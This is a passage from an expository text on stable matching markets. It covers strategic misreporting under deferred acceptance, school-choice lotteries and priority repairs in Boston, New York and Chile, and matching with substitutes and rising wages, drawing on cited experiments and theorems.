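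The rural hospitals theorem helps explain the case with 1,001 resources. It implies that the same resource stays empty in every stable matching, and that resource would accept any agent. So a matching of the others can be stable only if no agent prefers the empty resource to their own. A matching that is bad for the agents almost always fails this condition, which leaves only matchings close to the agents' best. Cai and Thomas (2019), in *The Short-Side Advantage in Random Matching Markets*, similarly explain the weakness of the larger side by showing that a stable matching could form almost as easily without any one of that side's members.

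With n agents and n + k resources, the agents' average choice is about

((n + k)/n) × ln((n + k)/k).

With 5 per cent more resources than agents, agents get roughly their third choice on average. They would do about equally well under a random serial dictatorship, which ignores the resources' rankings.

Unequal numbers may also explain the results on short lists. Ashlagi and colleagues point out that those proofs require lists short enough to leave many participants unmatched, so the markets behave as if the sides were very unequal even when the numbers are the same. They conclude that the set of stable matchings should usually be small, and in 2017 they knew of no evidence of a large one in any real market.

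### When counting heads misleads

The set of stable matchings can be large under other assumptions. Suppose there are 41 agents and 40 resources, and all the resources rank the same agent last. That agent can never displace anybody, so the other 40 compete as if the numbers were equal, and most of them can have several stable matches. Ashlagi and colleagues also found large sets in equal markets where, as in the three-by-three example, agents tend to prefer the resources that rank them lowest. Such preferences seem unusual, and even with them, a small difference in numbers made the set small. More often, participants on the same side partly agree about whom they want, which tends to shrink the set.

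Comparing the total numbers of workers and firms can also mislead about which side has the advantage. Suppose there are 30 workers and 40 firms, and every worker prefers the same 20 firms to the other 20. All 30 workers want the top 20 firms, so those firms can more or less choose whom they want. The ten workers they leave behind then have their pick of the other 20 firms. The set of stable matchings is small, but neither side as a whole has the advantage.

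Short lists can remove the advantage of the smaller side. Kanoria, Min and Qian (2020), in *Which Random Matching Markets Exhibit a Stark Effect of Competition?*, study random markets in which each participant ranks only some of the other side. When the numbers are slightly unequal in a market of size n, the smaller side does much better only if participants rank more than about (ln n)² others. Below that, the two sides do about equally well. For a market of 20,000, (ln n)² is about 98, far above the 15 or so programs on a typical residency list. The threshold is approximate and applies to very large random markets, but it suggests that a small surplus of applicants or posts would have little effect on which side of the residency match does better.

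## Can an agent gain by misstating its preferences?

The results so far assume that the submitted lists are true. Under deferred acceptance, an agent who makes claims can never gain by submitting a false list. The resources sometimes can, and no other way of choosing a stable matching would make true lists always best for both sides. Many people still misstate their preferences in markets where doing so can only hurt them.

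### No stable rule is safe for everyone

In 1982 Roth proved that no rule can always produce a stable matching and also make truthfulness the best policy for every participant. The proof needs only two applicants and two colleges with one seat each, with the same preferences as those in Gale and Shapley's first example.

| Applicant | Ranks colleges | College | Ranks applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
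| 1 | A, B | A | 2, 1 |
| 2 | B, A | B | 1, 2 |

One stable matching gives both applicants their first choice, and the other gives both colleges theirs. A stable rule has to pick one of the two.

Suppose the rule picks the stable matching that the applicants prefer. College A can then declare applicant 1 unacceptable, which leaves applicant 1 with B or nothing. Applicant 1 must go to B, which ranks them first, because the two would otherwise form a blocking pair. Applicant 2 must then go to A for the same reason. This is now the only stable matching, so the rule must choose it, and A gets applicant 2, whom it prefers.

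If the rule picks the colleges' favorite instead, applicant 1 can similarly get A by declaring B unacceptable. Someone gains by lying in either case, and Roth and Marilda Sotomayor later showed that this happens whenever a market with one place per resource has more than one stable matching.

### Why the claiming side has nothing to gain

The proof does not rule out protecting one side. Under deferred acceptance, no agent on the side that makes the claims can gain by misstating its preferences. Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved this in 1981, and Roth proved it independently. Roth calls the original proofs difficult, but a short one follows from the fact that, for a given set of lists, the same agents have places in every stable matching (the rural hospitals theorem).

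Suppose that, with everyone else's list unchanged, a false list gets agent i the resource s, while the true list gets them something worse or nothing. Now suppose i lists only s instead.

The matching that the false list produced would still be stable, because i has the only resource on the new list and nothing has changed for anyone else. So i has a place in at least one stable matching.

Next, suppose that i submits the true list but cuts it off after s. The procedure runs as it did with the full true list until s rejects i, who then has nothing left to claim and ends without a place. The resulting matching would also be stable if i had listed only s, since a shorter list gives i fewer ways to form a blocking pair. The rural hospitals theorem rules out having both this stable matching and one in which i gets s, so no false list can beat the true one.

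The other participants' lists fix a menu of resources that i can get, and the procedure gives i whichever of these i ranks highest, so i cannot gain by misstating its preferences. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) shows how to find the menu by leaving i out, having the resources make offers to the remaining agents, and collecting every resource that prefers i to the outcome it got. In the ten-stage example, leaving out α gives γ to A, δ to B and β to C, while D stays empty. C and D prefer α to these outcomes, but A and B do not, so α's menu is C and D. α cannot get A or B with any list, and with its true list it gets C, which it prefers to D.

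### How a resource can gain by shortening its list

When the agents make the claims, a resource can gain by truncation, which means striking agents off the bottom of its list. If it has one place, it should cut the list just below the best agent it has in any stable matching. The stable matching that is best for the resources remains stable after this cut, and it fills the place. By the rural hospitals theorem, every stable matching for the new lists therefore fills the place, including the one the procedure finds. Since the resource has struck off everyone worse than that best agent, it must get that agent or someone better.

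In the three-by-three example from the previous section, all the agents got their first choices and all the resources got their last. Suppose that A, which ranks β, γ, α, lists only β. A rejects α, who claims B and displaces β. Agent β then claims C and displaces γ. A rejects γ too, so γ claims B and displaces α. Agent α then claims C and displaces β, who claims A. Every resource now has its first choice, although only A misstated its preferences.

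Truncation is risky for a resource that misjudges its prospects. In the ten-stage example, D ends up with β, whom it ranks last, and would remain unmatched if it removed β from its list. There is also almost nothing to gain from truncation where nearly everybody has only one stable partner, as in the residency match.

The outcome is harder to predict when everyone chooses their list strategically. José Alcalde and Tayfun Sönmez showed that any matching that gives nobody an unacceptable partner can arise in equilibrium, where no participant can gain by changing only their own list. If everyone lists only their partner in that matching, nobody can get a different partner by changing their list. Such equilibria are implausible, since they may require someone to insist on a partner they rank near the bottom.

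Bailey and Tovey (2025), in *On the Gale-Shapley Algorithm for Stable Matchings*, assume that participants are minimally dishonest, meaning that they lie only as far as necessary and any more honest list would get them a strictly worse partner. The size of a lie is the number of pairs that the list puts in the wrong order. Bailey and Tovey prove that when the agents make the claims, every equilibrium of this kind gives the stable matching that is best for the *resources*.

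The proof has two main steps. First, only one matching can be stable for the submitted lists, because otherwise some resource could do better by truncating its list. Second, participants are honest about everyone they rank at least as high as their own partner, since they would gain nothing by lying about them. The resources' true best matching is therefore also stable for the submitted lists, so it must be the outcome.

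If this is right, letting the agents make the claims gives the other side the advantage. But the theorem assumes that everyone knows everyone else's true preferences, which is unrealistic in a large market. It also implies that the claiming agents all report truthfully, and many real ones do not.

### Firms with several posts

A firm with more than one post can gain from a false list even when the firms make the offers. In an example adapted from Roth, firm X has two posts and firm Y has one. X ranks the workers 1, 2, 3, and Y ranks them 2, 1, 3. Worker 1 prefers Y, while workers 2 and 3 prefer X.

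If X is truthful, it makes offers to workers 1 and 2, and Y makes an offer to worker 2. Worker 2 rejects Y, so Y makes an offer to worker 1, who accepts it and drops X. X then fills its second post with worker 3 and ends with workers 2 and 3. If X instead pretends that workers 1 and 3 are its favorites, it makes offers to them, Y makes an offer to worker 2, and all three accept. X prefers this outcome because it ranks worker 1 above worker 2. Being truthful hurts X because its offer to worker 2 leads Y to hire worker 1. A firm with a single post never loses one worker by making an offer to another in this way.

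X could also hide one of its posts. If it reports only one, it makes an offer to worker 1, Y makes an offer to worker 2, and both accept. X gains if it prefers worker 1 alone to workers 2 and 3 together. Sönmez proved in 1997 that under any stable rule, colleges can sometimes gain by misreporting their capacity, so the problem remains even when students propose.

### The change of rule in Boston

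Under immediate acceptance, even the side that makes the claims can gain by misstating its preferences. Suppose a student has top priority at her local school but prefers a popular one across town. If she lists the popular school first and fails to get in, the local school may already have given all its seats to students who listed it first. Her priority then no longer helps, and she loses a place she would have got by listing the local school first. Microeconomic Insights' *Research lessons for practical school choice policy* describes this as a need to balance preferences against chances of admission.

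In Lo and Wilson's four-agent example, agent 2 got its third choice when the agents made claims in rounds and acceptance was final. If agent 2 had listed its second choice, *d*, first, it would have got *d*, for which it has priority over agent 4. Under deferred acceptance, agent 2 gets *d* by listing its preferences truthfully.

Boston switched to deferred acceptance in 2005–06 to spare families the need to "game the system", as Roth puts it. In an experiment by Yan Chen and Sönmez, published in 2006, students misstated their preferences much more often under Boston's old rule than under deferred acceptance. Caterina Calsamiglia and colleagues later credited experimental work with an important role in persuading the school district to switch.

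*Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) points out that the guarantee holds only if agents can freely rank every school. School districts often break this condition. A student who may list only three schools gets no place if all three are out of reach, so she again has to consider her chances. *The Walras-Bowley Lecture* (2025) describes the same problem in Japanese daycare, where places are assigned by serial dictatorship but the lists have a maximum length. Parents then have a reason to leave out daycares that are unlikely to take their child.

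### People misstate their lists anyway

Some subjects in laboratory experiments also misstate their preferences, and limits on list length cannot explain this, because subjects can usually rank every school. Experimenters assign each subject a payoff for each school, so they know the true preferences and can compare them with the submitted list. In Chen and Sönmez's experiment, groups of 36 students competed for 36 seats at seven schools. Between 55 and 72 per cent were truthful under deferred acceptance, depending on how the experimenters had generated the preferences. Later experiments have found truthful shares ranging from 16 to over 90 per cent.

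Nearly all of these subjects were students. Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026), in *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, recruited 324 parents in and around Colchester, England, and divided them equally among three rules. Parents competed in groups of 18 for 18 seats at seven schools, and earned £55 for a seat at their first choice and £2 for a seat at their last. They knew their priority at each school and how many others had it as their first choice. Each parent submitted one ranking of all seven schools.

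Only 26 per cent of the parents submitted their true ranking under deferred acceptance, although 88 per cent had passed a quiz on how it works. The results for students were similar. Most of the parents' false lists made no difference to the school they got, but 13 per cent of the parents ended up with a worse school, on average more than two places lower in their true ranking, and none gained. The test of truthfulness was strict. Any swap made a list false, even one between schools ranked below a school where a seat was guaranteed.

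The parents were about as truthful under two other rules, neither of which is strategy-proof, but their lies hurt them more often (27 and 41 per cent of the time) than under deferred acceptance. In this experiment, deferred acceptance limited the damage from lying without making people more honest. Lack of ability does not fully explain the lying, since subjects who did better on a reasoning test were less likely to be truthful, and parents rarely made the plainest mistake, which is to rank something else above a first choice that is certain to admit you. One parent in 24 did so under deferred acceptance, compared with a third of the students.

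Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know people's true preferences. *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, by Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, studies a market where some of those preferences are clear. Since 2014, Israeli applicants for graduate study in psychology have gone through a version of deferred acceptance in which they rank funded and unfunded places separately. The funding is prestigious and carries no conditions, so nobody should prefer an unfunded place on the same program. The lists are also private, so applicants don't need to use them to look modest or keen.

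In 2014 and 2015, 704 lists included an unfunded place on a program that also offered funding. Of these, 137 (19.5 per cent) either ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out, although the organizers had told applicants in many ways to rank truthfully. Applicants whom no program found acceptable were twice as likely as others to make this error, so many of the errors must have made no difference to the outcome, though Hassidim and colleagues estimate that some applicants lost funding. The true rate of misstatement may well be higher, because this test cannot detect an applicant who ranks the wrong program first. Surveys described in the published version, *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, suggest that such misstatements are also common.

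Some people still misstate their preferences after taking part in a real match. In *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) gave 1,714 medical students a hypothetical version of the match they had just been through. Of these students, 23 per cent misstated their preferences, even though the procedure was the same and an explanation of it was available.

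Some truthful lists may not reflect understanding either. Pablo Guillen and Róbert Veszteg reversed the rule, so that subjects did best by listing the schools from worst to best. Far fewer subjects found the best strategy than under the ordinary rule, which suggests that some people are truthful under the ordinary rule just because it seems natural.

### Why the truth is not obviously best

Shengwu Li's 2017 explanation is that some strategy-proof rules make it easy to see that truthful reporting is best, while others require hard thinking about what everyone else might do. He calls a strategy obviously dominant if, at every point where a participant has to choose, the worst outcome it can lead to is at least as good as the best outcome of doing something else. A rule is obviously strategy-proof if every participant always has such a strategy.

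Deferred acceptance with submitted lists fails this test because the best outcome from a false list can be better than the worst outcome from a truthful one. A student who submits a truthful list may get her last choice or no school at all. If she swaps her top two schools, she may still get her first choice, provided her second choice rejects her and her first then accepts her. To see that the truthful list is still the safe choice, she has to check case by case that the false list never gets her a better school than the truthful one would have.

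Making claims one at a time does not, in general, make deferred acceptance obviously strategy-proof, because a student's first choice may hold her now and reject her later. A serial dictatorship in which agents choose in person is obviously strategy-proof, since an agent who picks their favorite remaining room gets it at once. Hassidim and colleagues note that their findings prompted Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski to look for an obviously strategy-proof way of running deferred acceptance. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski proved that none exists in general.

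How much this matters is less certain. Li's main evidence came from auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Subjects made fewer mistakes when the price rose on a clock until they dropped out than when they submitted sealed bids. Only the clock version is obviously strategy-proof. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) cites a later experiment by Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch, in which subjects submitted a sealed bid and then watched a clock carry it out. This is no more obviously strategy-proof than an ordinary sealed bid, yet it removed about half of the difference in mistakes. Letting subjects decide as the clock ran removed only another 12 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

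Zhang suggests that people find it easier to compare options that are nearly the same. Under deferred acceptance, two lists that differ only in the order of two neighboring schools give different results only when both schools are on the student's menu and no school ranked above them is. The student then gets whichever of the two she listed first, so she should list the one she prefers first. A series of swaps that each move a preferred school ahead of its neighbor turns any false list into the true one, and none of them can hurt her. Whether this reasoning would help real applicants is still a guess, since Zhang has proposed an experiment but not yet run it.

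### Explaining the rule differently

A clearinghouse can also explain the rule differently without changing it. In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) gave each of 542 people one of five descriptions. Everyone then played ten rounds of the same game, competing with three computerized players for four prizes, and took a test on whether a false ranking could ever help.

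| Description | Average test score | Truthful rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no information | 54% | 48% |
| The usual steps of claims and rejections | 56% | 56% |
| How to work out the menu, then the best item on it | 58% | 50% |
| A plain definition of strategy-proofness | 62% | 53% |
| A menu that your ranking cannot change, then the best item on it | 71% | 59% |

Among people who learned the usual steps, 76 per cent could work out a result without a mistake on the first attempt, but the group scored barely higher on the test than people who had learned almost nothing. People given the short menu description scored highest, probably because the reason to be truthful can be explained in one sentence: your ranking cannot change what is on the menu, and a true ranking gets you the best thing on it. Explaining how to calculate the menu obscured that point with detail.

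The effect on behavior was much smaller than the effect on understanding. People who scored above roughly 75 to 80 per cent on the test ranked truthfully most of the time. Below that level, truthful ranking varied little with the score. This is a correlation, and people who understood the rule better may also have differed in other ways.

Direct advice seems to work better, when it is correct. In an experiment by Koutout and colleagues, telling subjects to rank truthfully under deferred acceptance raised the share who did so by 19 percentage points. But families also get advice from each other. Tingting Ding and Andrew Schotter had each group of subjects advise the next and paid the advisers according to how well their successors did. Truthful reporting fell from 72 per cent in the early groups to 44 per cent in the late ones, whereas subjects who played repeatedly and learned from their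 own results became more truthful.

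## What do agents lose when priorities are respected?

The housing example showed that deferred acceptance can leave two agents each holding the place the other wants. Roth gives an example in which nobody holds a place at the start, with three agents and three resources that have one place each.

| Agent | Ranks resources | Resource | Ranks agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, A, C | A | 1, 2, 3 |
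| 2 | A, B, C | B | 3, 1, 2 |
| 3 | A, B, C | C | 1, 2, 3 |

Agent 1 claims B, while agents 2 and 3 both claim A and agent 2 gets it. Agent 3 then claims B and displaces agent 1, who claims A and displaces agent 2. Agent 2 claims B, is rejected, and ends up with C. Agent 1 now has A and agent 3 has B, but each would rather have what the other has. If they swapped, both would have their first choice and agent 2 would still have C.

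Agent 2's claim on A causes the loss. If agent 2 had claimed C first, agent 3 would have kept A and agent 1 would have kept B. The claim doesn't benefit agent 2 either, because it starts a chain of rejections that ends with agent 2 losing A. But if agent 3 kept A and agent 1 kept B, agent 2 and A would form a blocking pair, since agent 2 prefers A to C and has higher priority at A than agent 3.

If A and B are hospitals, each has the doctor it ranks first, and the swap would make both worse off. The matching is inefficient only if the rankings are priorities rather than preferences.

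Roth also proved that the loss is limited, in that no other matching can make every agent better off. The reason is simple when every agent is acceptable everywhere and gets a place. The last claim goes to a resource that still has a free place and so has rejected nobody. To do better, each agent would need a place at a resource that had rejected them, but the resources that did reject someone do not have enough places for everybody.

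### How lotteries add to the loss

Lotteries that separate students with equal priority can make this loss larger. Suppose school A has no reason to rank the three agents, and its order 1, 2, 3 came from a draw. Agent 2 then has priority over agent 3 only by luck. Under the school's real priorities the two are equal, so the swap would give a stable matching that is better for two agents and worse for none. Erdil and Ergin (2008), in *What's the Matter with Tie-Breaking?*, describe the effect of such draws as "artificial stability constraints".

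A district can hold one lottery for all its schools or a separate one at each. Suppose 800 students apply to two schools with 300 seats each. Half the students prefer one school, half prefer the other, and nobody has priority. With a single lottery, the 600 students with the best numbers get seats, nearly all at their first choice. With separate lotteries, a student has about an even chance at each school, so about 400 students get their first choice, 200 get their second, and 200 get no seat. Each school has about 100 students who would rather be at the other one.

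Without real priorities, the single lottery leaves no such swaps because it amounts to a serial dictatorship. When some schools have real priorities, a single lottery can still produce a matching that another stable matching improves on, as it does in the three-agent example if only A's ranking comes from a draw. But Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth (2009) prove in *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences* that every matching that separate lotteries can produce and no single lottery can has this flaw.

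Under a single lottery, a bad number counts against a student at every school. Mukhopadhyay, Strasser Ceballos and colleagues (2026), in *Rules, Choice, and Chance*, estimate how much the number matters in New York City, using preference lists that they generated to fit the published totals for 2024–25. In the luckiest tenth of students, 72 per cent got their first choice and 1.5 per cent got no place. In the unluckiest tenth, the figures were 13 and 44 per cent. For Chile, which uses separate lotteries, they calculate from students' actual lists that a single lottery would raise the share getting their first choice from 53.9 to 56.1 per cent. It would also raise the share without a place by 0.39 percentage points, since separate draws give students new chances further down their lists.

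### How many New York students could have moved up

New York's education officials originally wanted separate lotteries, which they thought were fairer. Their advisers, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth, could not persuade them with examples and simulations. The officials changed their minds only after seeing both versions run on the lists students had actually submitted.

Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues later measured the remaining loss using the lists of about 78,700 eighth-graders from 2006–07. Their figures are averages over 250 draws.

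| Matching | Students with first choice | Students with no place | Students in a blocking pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance, separate lotteries | 29,850 | 5,427 | 0 |
| Deferred acceptance, single lottery | 32,105 | 5,613 | 0 |
| Single lottery, then trades that respect real priorities | 32,702 | 5,613 | 0 |
| Single lottery, then all remaining trades | 34,708 | 5,613 | 34,899 |

Starting from the single-lottery assignment, about 1,488 students (1.9 per cent) could have moved to a school they preferred without violating any real priority or hurting anyone. Another 4,297 (5.5 per cent) could have moved up if priorities did not count. No trade helps the students without a place, because an extra student could get in only if a school had a free seat, and deferred acceptance would already have given that seat to any acceptable student who wanted it.

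In Boston the loss was tiny. Among about 2,900 applicants to elementary school, an average of 6.5 could have moved to a school they preferred without violating the real priorities, and relaxing those priorities would have helped fewer than one more. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues think the two cities differ because families' preferences differ, partly because of geography and transport and partly because the Boston children were younger.

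Losses appear much larger in random markets. An agent can take part in a trade only if they want someone else's place and someone else wants theirs. *The Distribution of Envy in Matching Markets* (2026) shows that, with 1,000 agents and 1,000 single places, only about 7.5 agents on average have a place that nobody else wants. As these markets grow, the share of agents whom no trade could help shrinks to zero. But the gains can be small, since an agent who moves from their sixth choice to their third out of 200 was already doing well. That may be why Che and Tercieux (2018) find that the inefficiency becomes negligible in large markets when preferences are unrelated, but persists when agents tend to want the same places.

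### Repairing the ties

Erdil and Ergin's repair, called stable improvement cycles, removes the loss that comes from lotteries and leaves real priorities alone.

1. Break the ties by lottery and run deferred acceptance.
2. For each place, list the agents who would rather have it than their own. Strike off anyone who has a lower real priority there than somebody else on the list.
3. Draw an arrow from each remaining agent to the agent who holds the place. If the arrows form a loop, everyone in it takes the place they point to.
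4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no loop is left.

In the three-agent example, suppose only A's ranking came from a lottery. Agents 2 and 3 both want A and have equal priority there, so both point to agent 1. Agents 1 and 2 both want B, but agent 1 has higher priority there, so only agent 1 points to agent 3. Agents 1 and 3 form a loop and swap A and B. If A's ranking were a real priority order, step 2 would remove agent 3 from the list for A, and the matching would not change.

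Each trade keeps the matching stable because the agent who takes a place has at least as much priority as everyone else who wanted it. Nobody starts wanting that place after the trade, since agents only move to places they like better. When no loops remain, no other stable matching can help one agent without hurting another. The theory holds, but the code behind Erdil and Ergin's simulations had a bug that sometimes produced unstable matchings. *Comment on `What's the Matter with Tie-Breaking'* (Demeulemeester, 2026) finds that slightly fewer students improve than Erdil and Ergin reported, though by more on average.

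A planner can also improve students' chances of getting each school before the lottery is drawn. *Smart Lotteries in School Choice* (2026) does this while ensuring that every possible result is stable, and achieves larger gains than by repairing the matching afterwards.

### Asking agents to waive their priority

Onur Kesten's efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (2010) deals with claims like agent 2's. Kesten calls an agent an interrupter if they hold a place, cause someone else's rejection, and later lose the place. Agents state in advance whether they will waive their priority where it cannot help them. The rule finds the last interrupter who agreed, deletes the resource they lost from their list, and runs deferred acceptance again.

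Qianfeng Tang and Jingsheng Yu later found a simpler version. If everyone consents, it works as follows.

1. Run deferred acceptance.
2. Find the resources that rejected nobody. Make their matches final and remove them together with their agents. Remove any agents who ended with nothing as well.
3. Run deferred acceptance again with the remaining agents and resources, and repeat until nobody is left.

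In the three-agent example, C rejects nobody, so agent 2 leaves with C whether or not it has consented. Agents 1 and 3 then start again. If agent 2 has consented, agent 1 gets B and agent 3 gets A. If not, no one who ranks below agent 2 at a resource agent 2 wanted may claim it. Agent 3 is then barred from A and claims B, which displaces agent 1 and leads back to the original allocation.

Consenting to a priority violation never changes what the consenting agent receives, and if everybody consents, the result is Pareto efficient. But in a laboratory experiment by Cerrone and colleagues, only 52 per cent consented. Ortega and Arribillaga (2026), in *Justifiable Priority Violations*, apply that rate to 34,666 Chilean applicants entering secondary school. They find that 2,897 applicants would get a school they prefer to their result under deferred acceptance if everybody consented, but only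 144 would if 52 per cent did. The drop is probably steep because one trade can override several students' priorities, and any of those students can block it.

Even with full consent, Kesten's rule may help fewer students than it could. *The Trade-off Between Minimal Instability and Larger Improvements over Deferred Acceptance* (2025) constructs markets in which a single trading cycle could help all but one of the students, but the rule instead swaps the assignments of two of them.

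### When the two repairs agree

Kesten's rule can also be limited to correcting the inefficiency caused by tie-breaking, if the lottery order is treated as waived and every real priority stays in force. In *Stable Improvement Cycle Mechanism Versus Efficiency-adjusted Deferred Acceptance Mechanism*, Kitahara and Okumura (2026) found that this version and stable improvement cycles always produce a stable matching that no other stable matching improves on. Each can produce every such matching if ties are broken in the right way, but the two may give different results from the same lottery draw.

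These results require priorities to be transitive, meaning that if one student outranks a second and the second outranks a third, the first also outranks the third. The priorities need not form a ranking, even one with ties. For instance, a school might put one student ahead of another only if the first scores at least ten points higher on a test. Neither of two students with scores of 100 and 92 outranks the other, and the same is true of students with 92 and 84, but the student with 100 outranks the one with 84.

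Selective consent can make priorities intransitive. Suppose Ana outranks Ben, Ben outranks Cleo, and Ana waives her priority over Cleo but keeps it over Ben. Stable improvement cycles can then stop too early, because Ben's priority can keep Cleo out of a school even when the same trade would give Ben a school he prefers and so remove his objection. Kesten's rule can instead violate Ben's priority over Cleo. Ana leaves the process early, and her priority then bars Ben from the school but not Cleo, so Cleo may get the seat even though Ben wants it and outranks her. Kitahara and Okumura know of no rule that avoids both problems.

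### The cost in truthfulness

Both repairs give agents a reason to lie. Suppose agent 1 really ranks the resources B, C, A. Deferred acceptance then gives C to agent 1, A to agent 2 and B to agent 3, and no trade is possible because agent 2 already has their first choice. If agent 1 submits B, A, C instead, deferred acceptance produces the result in Roth's example, and either repair (given a tie at A or agent 2's consent) moves agent 1 up to B. The lie and the repair together move agent 2 from their first choice to their last. Consent is therefore harmless only while the submitted lists stay the same, and in this example agent 2's consent makes it worthwhile for agent 1 to change theirs.

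Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues prove that no strategy-proof rule can improve on deferred acceptance for some agents without making others worse off. Suppose such a rule existed and sometimes gave an agent a resource s that they prefer to what deferred acceptance gives them. If that agent listed only s, deferred acceptance would give them nothing, since otherwise they could have gained under deferred acceptance by shortening their list. The improved rule places exactly the same agents as deferred acceptance, so it would also give them nothing. But then an agent who wants only s could get it by submitting the longer list, so the rule is not strategy-proof.

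In this sense, keeping truthful reporting safe meant that 1,488 New York students missed out on moving up to schools they preferred, even though the real priorities allowed it. That count comes from lists students submitted under a rule that made it safe to be truthful, and nobody knows what they would have submitted under a repaired rule. To gain from a lie like agent 1's, a student would need to predict a whole chain of rejections, and a wrong guess could leave them at a school they like less.

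### Why immediate acceptance is hardly better

Immediate acceptance is Pareto efficient if everybody is truthful, but in a large market the average student does little better under it than under deferred acceptance. Ortega (2026), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Immediate and Deferred Acceptance*, studies markets with n students and n single seats, where students' preferences are random and schools may have any priorities. Both mechanisms give the average student about their (ln n)th choice, because both end at about the time when every school has received a claim. In simulations with 10,000 students, the average was 8.44 under immediate acceptance and 9.74 under deferred acceptance, a gap of 13 per cent that shrinks towards zero as markets grow. About 63 per cent of students get their first choice under immediate acceptance, but a small group does badly enough to worsen the average.

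Some efficient rules do much better than deferred acceptance in random markets. In Ortega and Arribillaga's simulations with 200 students, the average rank of a student's assigned school, where 1 is the student's first choice, was 5.7 under deferred acceptance and 2.8 under Kesten's rule with full consent. When students' preferences were correlated, the averages were 30.9 and 8.6.

The comparison with immediate acceptance also assumes that students list schools truthfully, which immediate acceptance discourages. Haluk Ergin and Sönmez proved in 2006 that if students know each other's preferences and play their best strategies, none of them does better under immediate acceptance than under deferred acceptance. The result can change when students know only their own preferences, since those who care most about a popular school may be the ones who risk listing it first. Ortega cites several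 field studies that estimate students would be worse off after a switch to deferred acceptance.

### Rewarding students for ranking a school first

Some systems give students higher priority at schools they rank higher. Taiwan deducts points from a student's score at schools lower on their list, and in French-speaking Belgium the usual priorities apply only at a student's first choice. In *Optimal Incentive-Compatible Assignments with Endogenous School Priorities*, Echenique and Pereyra (2026) ask whether a planner can favor students who rank a school highly and still get truthful lists.

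Suppose that, with the 800 students and separate lotteries, each school admits students who rank it first before anyone else. Each school then fills its 300 seats from the 400 students who prefer it, so 600 students get their first choice instead of 400, and the number who get nothing stays at 200. A truthful student has a 75 per cent chance of getting her favorite school. Lying would give her the same chance of getting the other school instead, so she has no reason to lie.

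Echenique and Pereyra prove that a planner can nearly always improve on deferred acceptance with separate lotteries. If every school has to turn some students away, this rule is the planner's best option only when the value of placing a student at a school does not depend on the student's preferences. Under the rule, a student does strictly better with a truthful list than with any other, so the planner can shift a few seats towards students who rank a school highly without making it worthwhile for anyone to lie.

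There is less room for such favors when one school is more popular. Suppose that 700 of the 800 students prefer A. Under full first-choice priority, a student who prefers A and lists it first has a 43 per cent chance of A and a 29 per cent chance of B, but she is certain to get B if she lists B first. If having no place is worth zero to her, she gains by lying when B is worth more than 60 per cent as much to her as A. The planner therefore has to know how much students value each school to set the bonus, and Echenique and Pereyra assume that this is known.

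For a student to rank schools truthfully, she must also not know her lottery numbers. If she knew she had a bad number at A and a good one at B, she would list B first. New York now shows families their numbers before they apply. Eguchi (2026), in *The Limits of Rank-Dependent Priorities in School Choice*, requires a rule to be strategy-proof, to give a student no lower priority for ranking a school higher, and to produce a matching that is stable under the adjusted priorities. Any such rule gives the same result as deferred acceptance with the original priorities, so rewarding students for ranking a school higher has no effect. Echenique and Pereyra avoid this result by dropping the conditions on priorities and requiring only that truthful ranking be best for the student on average, before the draw.

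### When is a priority worth enforcing?

New York's figures strongly support respecting priorities. Allowing every trade would help 4,297 students and give 34,899 grounds for complaint, about eight for each student helped. More than 90 per cent of the blocking pairs involve programs that rank applicants themselves, so many of these schools could try to admit the student they prefer after the match. Truthful lists are also useful outside the match, because they let officials give families simple advice and show which schools are unpopular. New York has closed schools on that evidence.

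The case for relaxing priorities is that enforcing them often does nothing for the people they are supposed to protect. Agent 2, for example, gets C whether or not the others swap. When the priority came from a lottery, stable improvement cycles can remove the loss without violating anyone's real priority.

Ortega and Arribillaga propose a test for deciding which violations to allow. A rule may override a student's priority if the student also gains from the trades, or if no improvement on deferred acceptance could have helped them. No improvement could have helped agent 2, so the swap passes. Kesten's rule with full consent produces 9,262 violations among the Chilean secondary students, and 57 per cent of them pass. Ortega and Arribillaga's own rule allows only violations that pass the test, and it helps 412 students, compared with 144 under Kesten's rule with 52 per cent consent. Their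 rule needs nobody's consent, but it may be hard to defend to a parent. A family can check that their child had higher priority than the student who got the seat, but they would have to trust the district that no possible trade could have helped their child.

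## Which kinds of claim break the procedure?

Deferred acceptance works only if no resource has reason to reverse a rejection. Agents move down their lists assuming that a resource that has rejected them would not accept them later. This assumption is safe when each resource has a fixed number of places and ranks agents individually. It can fail when the value of one match depends on another, such as when a hospital wants a certain surgeon only if a certain anaesthetist comes too.

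The procedure keeps working if resources treat agents as substitutes. Let C(I) be the group that a resource chooses when the agents in the set I are available. For any larger set I′ that contains I, the condition is

C(I′) ∩ I ⊆ C(I).

The procedure requires that if a resource would choose an agent from a set of agents, it would also choose that agent from any smaller set drawn from it that still includes them. So if a hospital makes offers to five doctors and two refuse, it still wants the other three. Similarly, once a hospital has rejected a doctor, a new claim from somebody else never makes it want that doctor back. The requirement fails when agents are complements, meaning that losing one can lead a resource to drop another.

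The condition allows for more than a simple ranking. Roth describes hospitals that want 15 residents, ten in one program and five in another. If the second program fills only four places, the hospital takes an eleventh resident in the first. A rejection then leads the hospital to make an extra offer but never to withdraw one, so the procedure still works.

### Offers with rising wages

Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford added wages to the procedure in 1982. In their version, firms make the offers and may each hire a group of workers.

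1. Each firm starts with a low wage for every worker and makes offers to the group it likes best at those wages.
2. Each worker holds the best offer and rejects the others.
3. A firm raises its wage by one step for any worker who rejected it, then picks its favorite group again. It has to repeat the offers that workers are holding.
4. When no worker rejects an offer, the offers become final.

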